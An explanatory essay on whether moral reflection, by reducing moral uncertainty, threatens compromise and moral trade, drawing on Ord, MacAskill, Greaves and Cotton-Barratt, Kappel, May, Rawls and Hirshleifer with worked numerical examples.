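# Does Less Moral Uncertainty Threaten Compromise and Moral Trade?

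## What is moral trade, and why might clearer moral views threaten it?

Moral trade is exchange between people with different moral views that leaves each side better off by its own moral standards. Like tolerance and compromise, it helps people who disagree about right and wrong get along. Doubt seems to support some of these practices, because someone who is unsure of her own moral view has a reason to leave room for other people's. If people think harder about morality and become surer of different answers, they may find less reason to bargain with one another and may end up in conflict, perhaps over the whole long-term future.

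In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) explains the idea with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of animal suffering in the modern meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He enjoys many vegetarian dishes but mostly eats meat, since he finds it a bit more convenient and thinks animals don't matter morally. Each wishes the other would do more, so they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how well they are keeping to it.

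Paul would not have given up meat for the animals' sake, but under the deal his change of diet sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and he thinks that is well worth a small sacrifice. Victoria cares about poverty too (she used to give about $100 a year), but not enough to give 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. She gives it under the deal because Paul's change of diet roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

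Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This excludes some trades that both sides value morally. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, they may both think the world is better for it, but their different needs made the swap possible. The definition does include a vegetarian paying someone to stop eating meat, where one side gains morally and the other gains money. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) applies the idea to political opponents, arguing that the differences that usually divide Democrats and Republicans make moral trade between them possible.

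In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what happens if the parties make no deal. For Victoria and Paul, it is the life they were already leading, with Paul eating meat and Victoria giving her $100. The gains from trade are how much better each side does with the deal than without it, judged by its own standard. Ord represents every available option as a point with two scores, one from each party's moral view. A deal that both will freely accept has to beat the disagreement point on both scores. We can't simply add the two gains together, because Victoria and Paul measure them by different standards. The disagreement point can also be hard to identify. Victoria has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know.

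Neither friend in this story needs to have any moral doubts. They can trade just because their values differ, and if all accommodation between moral opponents worked that way, clearer views wouldn't obviously do it much harm. The worry is about the accommodation that people offer because they are unsure of their moral views.

### Moral uncertainty, hedging and compromise

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral view is right, or which one you would accept after reflection. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about the nets, but she is unsure whether she is obliged to give the money away because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

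Someone who thinks that morality has no objective answers can be in Alice's position too. She can be unsure of her "idealized values", Gloor's term in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* for what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. On either view, the obvious way to find out is moral reflection, which means sustained reasoning, alone or with others, about what one should value.

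A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.6 that she must give the £20 away and 0.4 that she may spend it on herself. MacAskill and colleagues use numbers like these without assuming that real credences are so exact. Alice hedges if her doubt leads her to pick an option that does fairly well on both views, such as a £10 meal and two nets. Whether hedging is better than following one view entirely depends on her credences and the stakes.

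A compromise is an arrangement between two or more people in which each side accepts less than it wants most. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* (Kappel 2018) gives a simple example. Adele's moral view leads her to favour policy X, Betty's leads her to favour policy Z, and policy Y lies somewhere between. If they settle on Y, they have compromised about policy, but each may keep her moral beliefs unchanged. Victoria and Paul also compromised in the broad sense, since Victoria would have preferred Paul to be vegetarian without giving anything in return. Their deal would not fit Kappel's narrower pattern, because it paired two different issues instead of finding a middle position on one.

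Hedging between two moral theories can look like a compromise between two people. Ord points out that the options can be scored in much the same way in both cases, but a single person who half believes each theory has no disagreement point, because there is no other party with whom she could fail to reach a deal. How much weight she gives a moral view therefore depends on how plausible she finds it, while in a bargain its weight depends on what its supporters could do without a deal. A view with few and weak supporters may do much better when other people are unsure whether it is right than when its supporters have to bargain with them.

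### Three things a person can be unsure of

Moral uncertainty is only one of the uncertainties that make people readier to accommodate each other. It is easy to confuse with two others.

Alice is unsure which moral view is right, and more facts about bed nets would not help her. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, also distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about one's own values. Moral uncertainty gives a person reason to accommodate others because they may be right.

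A person can also be unsure which moral view she will hold later or which position she will occupy. Suppose Paul is certain that animals don't matter but suspects he may feel differently in ten years. Or suppose a religious group is helping to write a constitution without knowing whether its members will be a majority or a minority when it takes effect. Theorists call a situation like the group's a veil of uncertainty. Even if the members have no doubts about their creed, they have a self-protective reason to want fair treatment for minorities.

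Finally, a person can be unsure which side will win a struggle. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI that would let the winner impose its values on the future. The ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting on has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could remove only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and keep some of everything for the sake of diversity. If each side rates that arrangement at 60, both should prefer it to the fight, even if neither suspects that the other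 has a point. Tomasik says compromise remains important even for someone who doesn't care at all about the other side's goals.

Moral reflection directly reduces a person's uncertainty about which moral view is right. It also reduces her uncertainty about her future opinions, because she has less reason to expect to change her mind about something she has thought through. It doesn't reduce her uncertainty about whether she will be rich or poor, whether she will be in a majority or a minority, or who would win a fight. It could indirectly make the winner easier to guess if everyone's considered views became public, because people could then count supporters. But that requires information about other people, which she can't get by reflecting on her own values.

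### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that reflection endangers compromise runs as follows.

1. Moral uncertainty gives people reasons to accommodate values other than their own.
2. Moral reflection reduces moral uncertainty.
3. Different people who reflect reach different conclusions.
4. Nothing else fully replaces the reasons for accommodation that people lose when their doubts go.
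5. When bargains fail, conflict follows.

If all five hold, reflection raises the risk of conflict. The argument depends on each of them. For instance, if reflection brought everyone to the same view, there would be no moral opponents to bargain with, and people's certainty would do no damage.

No single author seems to have put the five together. The parts have separate defenders, some of whom hold only a qualified version.

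The French philosopher André Comte-Sponville makes the boldest form of the claim that doubt supports accommodation. *Tolerance And Intellectual Humility* (2010) reports, and goes on to dispute, his thesis that tolerance has a place only where knowledge is lacking. Kappel is more careful. He thinks that when Adele finds that Betty, who disagrees with her, is as thoughtful and knows the arguments as well as she does, Adele should often become less confident in her own view. Her credence might drop from 0.9 to 0.6. The drop does not by itself give her a moral reason to compromise, because she still thinks her view is more likely right than wrong, and the middle policy may be no less doubtful than the extremes. Here Kappel agrees with the philosopher Simon May, who calls such doubt "normatively inert". But Adele may already have had other reasons to compromise, such as respect, inclusion or reciprocity.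 Kappel claims that these can weigh relatively more once her confidence has fallen, and may then be enough to justify compromise.

Most writers assume without much argument that reflection reduces uncertainty. This follows almost directly from Gloor's picture, in which a person is unsure where reflection would lead her, because reflecting for a while should tell her something about where she will end up. Kappel's example shows that reflection can also increase uncertainty, at least for a time, when it includes taking seriously the fact that others disagree.

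Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, states the prediction of divergence clearly in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, humanity has so far walked only the ten metres.

The claim that nothing fully replaces doubt as a reason to compromise needs the most explanation, because ordinary gains from trade, fear of losing a struggle, the wish for stability, or respect for opponents might replace it. Forethought offers part of a case for the claim. It expects trade to yield little between people who care about the far future as much as the present and whose values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. If each side has its own very particular idea of the best use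 of everything, hardly any arrangement will serve both much better than simply dividing the resources. But Forethought sees potential for enormous gains in many other cases, and considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a very good future.

Tomasik treats an all-or-nothing fight as the alternative to compromise, and thinks a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it. Forethought adds the danger of threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat great numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does care.

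London and Mohseni come closest to directly denying the whole argument. They hold that getting clearer about one's values makes bargaining easier. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives each what they wanted. London and Mohseni prove more generally that, in expectation, refining one's values turns a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, into one where both can gain. However, they model people sharpening commitments they already have, and set aside cases where reflection leads someone to different commitments. The five-premise argument is largely about people who gave weight to several moral views and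 come to hold just one.

### Why it matters to those who favour reflection

Moral reflection has seemed like one of the few things that people of every moral outlook can support. If morality has a right answer, reflection is the way to look for it. If it has none, reflection still helps people find out what they would value if they understood more. Gloor therefore describes deferring to reflection as a strategy that is robust under metaethical uncertainty, meaning that it makes sense whichever account of the nature of morality is true. Tomasik argues that open moral debate benefits many factions at once, to the extent that they welcome it, because changing an open-minded person's opinion helps that person. Christiano (2021), in *decoupling deliberation from competition*, wants to shield people's thinking about their values from the struggle for money and power, so that they have the time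 and safety to change however they choose.

Tomasik recommends compromise for much the same reason, as a project that people with almost any values can share. The five premises imply that these two widely shared projects can interfere with each other.

Suppose that many of Victoria's neighbours have a credence of 0.1 that animals matter as much as she thinks, and that this doubt leads them to eat a little less meat and accept stricter farming laws. Then they reflect, and most of them conclude that animals don't matter at all. Victoria loses those concessions. To get them back, she has to offer something in return, as she did with Paul, and she has only so much to offer. By her standard, her neighbours' reflection has made the world worse, however well they reasoned. She could still welcome it beforehand if she expected it to persuade most of them of her view, but the prediction that views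 will diverge gives her little reason to expect that.

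## Why would people unsure of their own values make room for other values?

Victoria's neighbours gave her view of animals a credence of only 0.1, yet it changed what they ate. Whether that made sense depends on how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral view is right. She could act on the view she finds most likely, a rule that philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, a credence of 0.1 in a rival view has no effect on what she does, and neither does a credence of 0.4 if she gives the other 0.6 to a single view. If that were the right rule, doubt would rarely give anyone a reason to accommodate other people's values, so resolving that doubt through reflection would remove few such reasons.

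The rule has defenders, but it fails easily. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, and gives the other 10 percent to egoism. She finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9 percent. Egoism is now more likely than any one of them, so under the rule she should act selfishly. The rule also ignores how much is at stake on each view.

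### Weighing views by credence and stakes

The most widely defended alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, you multiply its score on each moral view by your credence in that view, then add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total. Gamblers can calculate their expected winnings in the same way, but here you are also unsure what counts as a good result.

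Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A group can use its resources purely, which scores 100 on its own view and 0 on its rival's. Or it can use them in a mixed way, which scores 80 on its own view and 60 on its rival's. Suppose the group has credence c in its own view and gives the rest, 1 − c, to its rival's view. The expected scores are:

- Pure use: 100c
- Mixed use: 80c + 60(1 − c) = 60 + 20c

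Mixed use scores higher than pure use as long as c is below 0.75. A group that is 60 percent sure of its own values scores 72 with mixed use and 60 with pure use, so it accommodates its rival without being asked. A group that is 90 percent sure scores 78 with mixed use and 90 with pure use, so it keeps everything for its own view unless its rival offers something in return. Because the switch is sudden, the rival loses nothing if reflection raises c from 0.5 to 0.7, but its score falls from 60 to 0 if c rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

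The result depends on mixed use being an unusually good deal, since it takes 20 points from the group's own view and gives 60 to the rival's. Ordinary splitting doesn't offer such a good deal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor who is torn between two views. On one, which she thinks 60 percent likely, a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and on the other the reverse is true. Every dollar she moves to deworming raises the expected total, so under the rule she should send all of it there, though many people would split the money. Newberry and Ord explain that this happens so often because, on a graph with one axis for each view, a middle option can win only if it lies beyond the straight line that joins the two extremes. Under this rule, then, doubt leads to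 a middle course only when there is one that both views rate highly.

The result also depends on how the group divides the rest of its credence. Suppose the group gives 0.6 to its own view, 0.1 to its rival's and 0.3 to other views on which the two uses are equally good. Pure use now beats mixed use by 60 to 54. In general, mixed use wins only if the group's credence in its rival's view is more than a third of its credence in its own. A person can therefore be very unsure of her own view and still have no reason to accommodate a particular opponent. Kappel makes the same point about Adele and Betty, who disagree about policy. Adele's confidence in her own view might fall to 0.5 while she still finds Betty's view very unlikely.

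The arithmetic also assumes that a point on the rival's scale is worth a point on the group's own. The threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.6 if it were worth half a point, and rise to about 0.86 if it were worth two. Philosophers don't agree on how to set this exchange rate, and some think there isn't one. Kaczmarek and colleagues ask how anyone could put an absolutist view, which sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, on the same scale as a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. MacAskill and colleagues treat expected choiceworthiness as the default, and defend other rules for cases where the calculation isn't well defined.

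### A parliament or a marketplace in the head

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way around the problem in 2006. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. You don't have to compare the views' scales, because a view's power depends only on its number of delegates.

Newberry and Ord, who worked out the idea in detail, apply it to a diner called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates think only human welfare matters and want her to have the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 think that eating pork is always wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, she would have the pie. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because many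 delegates strongly object to the pie, some strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

If a simple majority could decide everything, a view with 51 delegates would never need to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Afterwards, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary and can keep believing in the lottery. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, because it believes it could lose. In the illustration, a majority of 90 delegates that refused every deal would expect a score of 90, so it should accept any deal that it rates higher than that. A majority of 99 should accept only a deal that it rates above 99.

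Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate and the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. They take each view's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of the person's credence in that view, and multiply the results. For two views with credences p₁ and p₂, the best option is the one that maximises:

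(gain on view 1)^p₁ × (gain on view 2)^p₂

A product is small whenever one of its factors is small, so the formula favours options that do fairly well on both views. In one of their examples, each extreme option scores 1 on one view and 0 on the other, while a middle option scores 0.7 on both. The middle option wins for every credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

A single mind has no disagreement point, so the theorist has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each view. In *Wheeling and dealing*, the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to improve wellbeing, treats the mind more like a marketplace. It divides the person's money and time among the views in proportion to her credence in each, and if there is no deal, each share goes to what its view favours. In the institute's example, someone has 60 percent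 credence in a view that favours preventing human extinction and 40 percent in one that favours fighting poverty. She splits her resources 60 to 40 if the two views have nothing to trade.

Two moral views that a person is torn between can sometimes both do better by compromising. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn equally between a view on which more births are better and a view on which fewer are. If she gives half her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Both views prefer malaria nets to this split, so she should give all the money to nets.

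These models can be applied to the group with pure and mixed uses. Suppose it can split its resources between the two uses, with the scores split in proportion, and could also give everything to its rival's view (0 and 100). The table shows the share of resources for mixed use; the rest goes to the group's own view. The middle column of results uses Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula. The last column uses the version from Kaczmarek and colleagues, where credence sets each view's starting share and the gains are then multiplied without the powers.

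| Credence in own view | Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Bargaining, with the worst result for each view as the disagreement point | Bargaining, with a proportional split as the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | all | all | all |
| 0.80 | none | all | two thirds |
| 0.90 | none | half | one third |
| 0.95 | none | one quarter | one sixth |
| 0.99 | none | one twentieth | one thirtieth |

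In every column, the concession falls to zero at full certainty. Under expected choiceworthiness, a group that is 80 percent sure already concedes nothing, so its rival has nothing more to lose from the group's further reflection. Under either form of bargaining, the concession shrinks along with the remaining doubt, so a group that goes from 90 to 95 percent sure halves its concession.

People don't always compromise with a moral view they find only slightly plausible. The Happier Lives Institute imagines two of a person's moral views bargaining, one with £1,000 that wants to save lives and one with £1 that wants a smaller population. The richer view may prefer to let the other undo a pound's worth of its work rather than move all its money to a compromise. In that case, the person would stop making concessions to the smaller view well before they became certain it was wrong.

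In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their bargaining formula can recommend splitting a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare, which many people want to do. But it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly, and most of those people would not accept that. It can also give different answers depending on whether a person considers her decisions separately or together. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves open which approach is better.

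### Toleration and the possibility of being wrong

The idea behind these models is much older. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of a truth that the accepted view leaves out. People who accept that they might be wrong therefore have a reason to let others speak and try out different ways of living.

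Mill thought fallible people could act on their beliefs with confidence, provided that everyone else remained free to challenge them. His argument therefore supports broad freedom of speech and private conduct, but it gives a legislator little reason to vote for half of a policy she opposes. Mill also had a reason for free discussion that doesn't depend on doubt. He argued that even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged forget the grounds for it and hold it as a dead dogma.

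In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked why thoughtful people go on disagreeing about morality and religion. He listed causes that he called the burdens of judgement: the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts are vague, and everyone's judgement reflects the life they have led. People can therefore disagree without being stupid or selfish. Rawls concluded that it is unreasonable to use the power of the state to repress views that reasonable people can hold.

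Rawls took care not to rest this argument on doubt. A devout Catholic can be sure of her faith and still see how an equally careful neighbour might not share it. She has to accept a claim about how people form beliefs, and she can do that however confident she is in her own. If Rawls is right, reflection threatens toleration only when it leads people to conclude that their opponents are unreasonable as well as mistaken.

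### Does disagreement itself give a reason to compromise?

People who tolerate each other only have to leave each other alone, but people who compromise have to support a policy that they think is worse. The dispute over whether doubt can justify this began with May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*.

May writes about a politician called Jane, who favours a right to abortion with public funding. Jane compromises if she still thinks her position is best but accepts less because others disagree. If she loses an argument and changes her mind, she has corrected her position instead. She may have pragmatic reasons to compromise, such as a lack of votes. The question is whether she also has a principled reason, one that would apply even if an election victory let her pass whatever she liked.

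Several philosophers have thought that people unsure of their own values have reason to make room for others, some of them because people can be wrong about morality. George Sher, for example, argued that there are good considerations on both sides of the abortion question, so each side should admit that it might be wrong. Once people admit this, respect and mutual accommodation may require them to give ground. Sher proposed giving up public funding for abortion.

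May calls this kind of doubt inert. Jane can be no surer of a halfway policy than of her own, so by compromising she would accept a moral loss "without any offsetting gain in epistemic reassurance". Even if she is very unsure, she should choose whatever the arguments best support after accounting for the risks. She can still show respect for her opponents by answering their arguments carefully and working with them on other matters.

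Kappel thinks doubt still matters indirectly, because of what he calls the Reduced Weight Principle. It holds that the less credence you give to a moral commitment, the less weight you should give to the considerations it picks out. Suppose Adele favours abortion rights, partly because she believes an early fetus has no moral standing, while Betty believes it has full standing. Both also care about women's autonomy, health, inclusion and reciprocity. As each becomes less sure about the fetus, these shared values may lead her to favour a policy the other side can accept.

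Kappel concedes that this looks a lot like a change of mind, since Adele ends up thinking the middle policy is best, all things considered, and hasn't negotiated anything with Betty. May would probably call it a correction. He could say the same about the group in the illustration that chose mixed use at 60 percent confidence, because it was choosing what looked best given its doubts. But the label makes little difference to the rival. Either way, the group gave something up because of its doubts, and it would have less reason to do so without them.

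Andersen's *What does morality require when we disagree?* answers May without relying on doubt. He argues that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we oppose, which is possible only if disagreement can change which political position is right, all things considered. If disagreement can do that for voting, it can do it for compromise too. Andersen groups compromise with voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin, as procedures people might use when they disagree about justice.

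May and Andersen reach opposite conclusions about principled compromise, but reflection threatens it less in their accounts than in Sher's. Jane lacks votes and has a duty to accept the result of an election whether or not she has doubts. Reflection could remove only the reasons that Sher and Kappel describe, and in Kappel's account those matter only when the other reasons are almost enough.

### Sceptics who wanted everyone to conform

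The historian Richard Tuck argued in *Scepticism and Toleration in the Seventeenth Century* (1988) that some of the great doubters of the past did not champion toleration, which suggests that doubt does not naturally lead to it. In the late sixteenth century, during the religious wars in France and the Low Countries, writers such as Michel de Montaigne and Justus Lipsius doubted that anyone could settle the disputed questions. Lipsius concluded that a state should have one religion, and that the ruler should punish those who publicly disturbed it but could mostly leave quiet dissenters alone. On this view, if nobody knew which church was right, there was little reason to risk a civil war over the freedom to join a different one.

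The reasoning has some merit. A person who spreads her credence thinly over many religions sees little difference in religious value between one official church and another, so she has to choose on other grounds. Lipsius chose on the basis of peace, which he believed required uniformity. Someone with the same doubts who believed that persecution caused the wars would have reached the opposite conclusion.

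Doubt removes one motive for persecution, which is confidence that you are saving people from error, but it doesn't supply a reason to protect dissenters. In models of hedging, that reason comes from giving the dissenters' view a positive credence and considering what matters on that view. If their faith might be true, and it forbids them to attend another church, then a ruler has to count forcing them to attend as a possible wrong. A sceptic who suspends judgement gives their faith no such weight. So doubt supports toleration much better in people who think their opponents might be right than in people who think nobody can tell.

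### Small credences with enormous stakes

Thinking that other people might be right can also lead to extremes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. She has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any one time, which is more than a billion for every human being. When she multiplies her tiny credence that insects can feel by their number, helping them seems more important than anything else. Although she remains almost sure that the project is worthless, she devotes almost all her time, money and energy to it.

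The same thing happens in the illustration if one point on the rival's scale is worth a hundred on the group's own. A group that is 95 percent sure of its own view then scores 95 with pure use, 376 with mixed use and 500 if it gives everything to its rival's view. Giving everything away makes room for other values, but it isn't moderate. The effect could just as well make people intolerant. Someone might give a small credence to a religion on which unbelievers suffer forever, and conclude that she should suppress unbelief.

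Defenders of internal bargaining reply that expected choiceworthiness causes this problem, not doubt itself. Under their approach, a view with a credence of 1 percent starts with 1 percent of the resources, however much its supporters think is at stake. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that multiplying one view's scores by ten raises Nash's product by the same factor for every option, so the same option still wins. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that an unlikely view can still determine the choice if the disagreement point is bad enough for the likelier view to leave it in a very weak bargaining position.

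Protection of this kind can also produce circular preferences. Newberry and Ord describe a parliament with three equally large parties that prefers option A to B, B to C, and C to A. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about decisions under factual uncertainty. It implies that any approach must be reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or circular in this way. Some philosophers would rather accept Heiyau's conclusion than circular preferences. Another option is to keep expected choiceworthiness but rescale every view to have equal influence, so that no view wins just because its numbers are large.

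How much a rival loses when the group reflects therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the credences. With equal scales, the group in the illustration withdraws its support once it is more than 75 percent sure of itself. If the rival's scale is a hundred times larger, the group keeps handing over everything until it is about 98 percent sure, and doesn't return to using everything for its own values until it is about 99.7 percent sure. A little reflection could therefore end the concessions to a rival with modest claims, but a rival with enormous claims could keep them until the group is almost certain.

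## How can learning your values destroy a bargain you would have accepted before?

The group choosing between pure and mixed use gains, by its own standard, from thinking harder before it chooses. If it is 60 percent sure of its own view and acts now, it picks mixed use and scores 72. Suppose that reflection would tell it for certain which view is right. There is a 60 percent chance that its own view is right, in which case it would switch to pure use and score 100. There is a 40 percent chance that its rival's view is right, in which case it would stay with mixed use and score 60. Its expected score with reflection is therefore 84, which is 12 points higher than if it acts now. The rival is worse off, because it would have got 60 for certain from mixed use and, on the group's estimate, now has only a 40 percent chance of that. Its expected score drops to 24.

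The group's gain follows from a general result about people who maximise expected utility, the counterpart of expected choiceworthiness for uncertainty about facts. Such a person can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before she decides, because she could ignore what she finds and take the option that looked best beforehand. If some finding would make her prefer a different option, looking raises her expected utility.

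The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage with the result and extends it to people whose evidence is uncertain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Moral reflection may not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the plausible decision rules that philosophers have proposed for them. Someone who is unsure of her values may well have such beliefs or desires. The theorem also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change how well her options will work. That is reasonable for a person deciding alone, but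 in a group, other people may hear the same news and withdraw an offer in response.

### Why a group might pay not to know

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out what happens when everyone hears the news. He describes an economy with a single good, corn, and two possible futures. Everyone will have 200 units of corn in the good future and 80 in the bad one. People can trade claims in advance, such as a promise to deliver corn only in the bad future.

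If one person secretly learns that the good future is coming, she can sell her claims for the bad future to people who don't know they are worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. But if everyone learns it, nobody will buy those claims, and everyone ends up with 200 units, as they would have without the information.

Public news can do harm when people's prospects differ. For example, if one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years, each would gladly promise to share a good harvest in return for the same promise. But if a reliable forecast reaches them both before they have agreed, the farmer it favours no longer has any reason to promise. Hirshleifer called the danger added by such news "distributive risk". He concluded that a community of risk-averse people, who prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, would pay a well-informed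 outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. Economists now call the harm from such early news the Hirshleifer effect.

Hirshleifer added that the harm disappears if people trade before the news arrives, which he thought was the more realistic order. He also noted that news can help people produce more, for example if the farmers learn what to plant, so a community has to weigh that gain against the extra risk.

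### A moral version

The same thing can happen when people learn about their own values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members of a community jointly own a large tract of land and are undecided between the two views in Tomasik's example. Deep ecologists want to keep the land wild, and welfarists want to reduce the suffering of the animals on it. Each member thinks she is equally likely to hold either view after reflection. They expect to form two camps of almost equal size, and the larger camp will control all the land, so each member has about an even chance of ending up on the winning side.

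Suppose also that each member scores the outcome by the square root of the share of land that goes to the view she ends up holding. All of the land scores 1, half scores about 0.707, and none scores 0. The first half of the land adds 0.707 and the second half only 0.293, so the values have diminishing returns.

If the winning camp takes everything, each member's expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If they agree now to split the land equally, each member scores 0.707 whichever camp she joins, so everyone should want to sign.

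Now suppose they reflect and count the camps before discussing a split. Members of the larger camp will score 1 if they refuse and 0.707 if they agree, so they refuse. Members of the smaller camp would welcome an equal split but have nothing to offer in return. Each member's expected score, judged before the reflection, has fallen from 0.707 to 0.5, even though nobody has reasoned badly or become less generous.

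The loss depends on diminishing returns. If a member's values are linear, half the land is worth 0.5 to her, the same as the expected value of an even chance of getting all of it. She therefore has no reason to sign the agreement and loses nothing when reflection makes it impossible.

Reflection may also do some good. People with considered values might manage the land better, just as the forecast might help the farmers to plant the right crop. Suppose that reflection multiplies every score by 1 + b. Members who reflect first and let the winner take everything then expect 0.5(1 + b), while members who split the land and never reflect get 0.707. Reflecting first is better only if b is greater than about 0.41, so reflection has to make the land at least 41 percent more valuable to its owners. (Splitting the land first and reflecting afterwards would beat both, as long as the agreement held.)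 The figure varies with how quickly returns diminish:

| How value depends on share of the land | Winner takes all | Equal split | Improvement needed for reflecting first to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| Share to the power 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 7 percent |
| Square root of share | 0.5 | 0.71 | 41 percent |
| Share to the power 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 68 percent |

The gain needed from reflection also depends on the number of camps. If reflection divided the members evenly among ten views, and they still valued land at the square root of their share, winner-takes-all would be worth 0.1 and an equal split 0.316. Reflection would then have to more than triple the value of the land to make up the difference. People therefore gain more from an early agreement when they expect their views to move further apart.

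A member who privately reflects and finds she is a welfarist still compares 0.5 with 0.707, and still prefers the split, until she also learns which camp is larger. Her reflection alone could change her preference only if everyone already knew which view would be in control, perhaps because the law favoured it, and she was unsure only whether she would come to share that view.

Partial knowledge makes the terms more unequal before it rules out a deal. A camp that thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning will still accept half the land, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.707, slightly more than 0.7. At 90 percent it will insist on at least 81 percent of the land, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. The weaker camp, with a 10 percent chance of winning everything, would accept any share above 1 percent, so some deals still suit both camps, but none is close to equal.

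Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a rescue with a similar structure. A flood is about to reach two mineshafts, one with 10 giraffes and the other with 20 canaries. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts open, in which case some of each survive. She thinks two views are equally likely to be right: Peter Singer's, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which (for the sake of the example) it counts a quarter as much. She imagines that each view has a representative and that a coin toss decides which one chooses.

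| | Score on Singer's view | Score on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 |

Without an agreement, Singer's representative would save the canaries and Kagan's would save the giraffes, so their expected scores are 15 and 7.5. Before the toss, they both prefer to leave the shafts open. After it, the winner would do better by breaking the agreement: Singer's representative would score 20 instead of 16, or Kagan's would score 10 instead of 8. Kaczmarek and colleagues can stipulate that imaginary representatives keep their contracts, but the owners of the land would need some way to enforce theirs.

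### Does it matter to you now what you will value later?

The land example assumes that each member now wants to satisfy whichever values she ends up with. This makes sense if she thinks of reflection as finding out what she really values. She doesn't yet know whether she is an ecologist or a welfarist, so she protects herself against both possibilities.

But she may already have values and expect to lose them. Suppose everyone in the community is now an ecologist, and they expect reflection to turn about half of them into welfarists. A member who cares only about her present values has no reason to set land aside for a view she rejects, even if she will later hold it herself. By her present standard, dedicating all the land to wilderness today scores 1, an equal split scores 0.707, and waiting to see which camp wins scores 0.5. So she and her neighbours should lock in wilderness while they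 still agree. They might also discourage one another from reflecting. Uncertainty about their future values would then make them less willing to compromise with a rival view.

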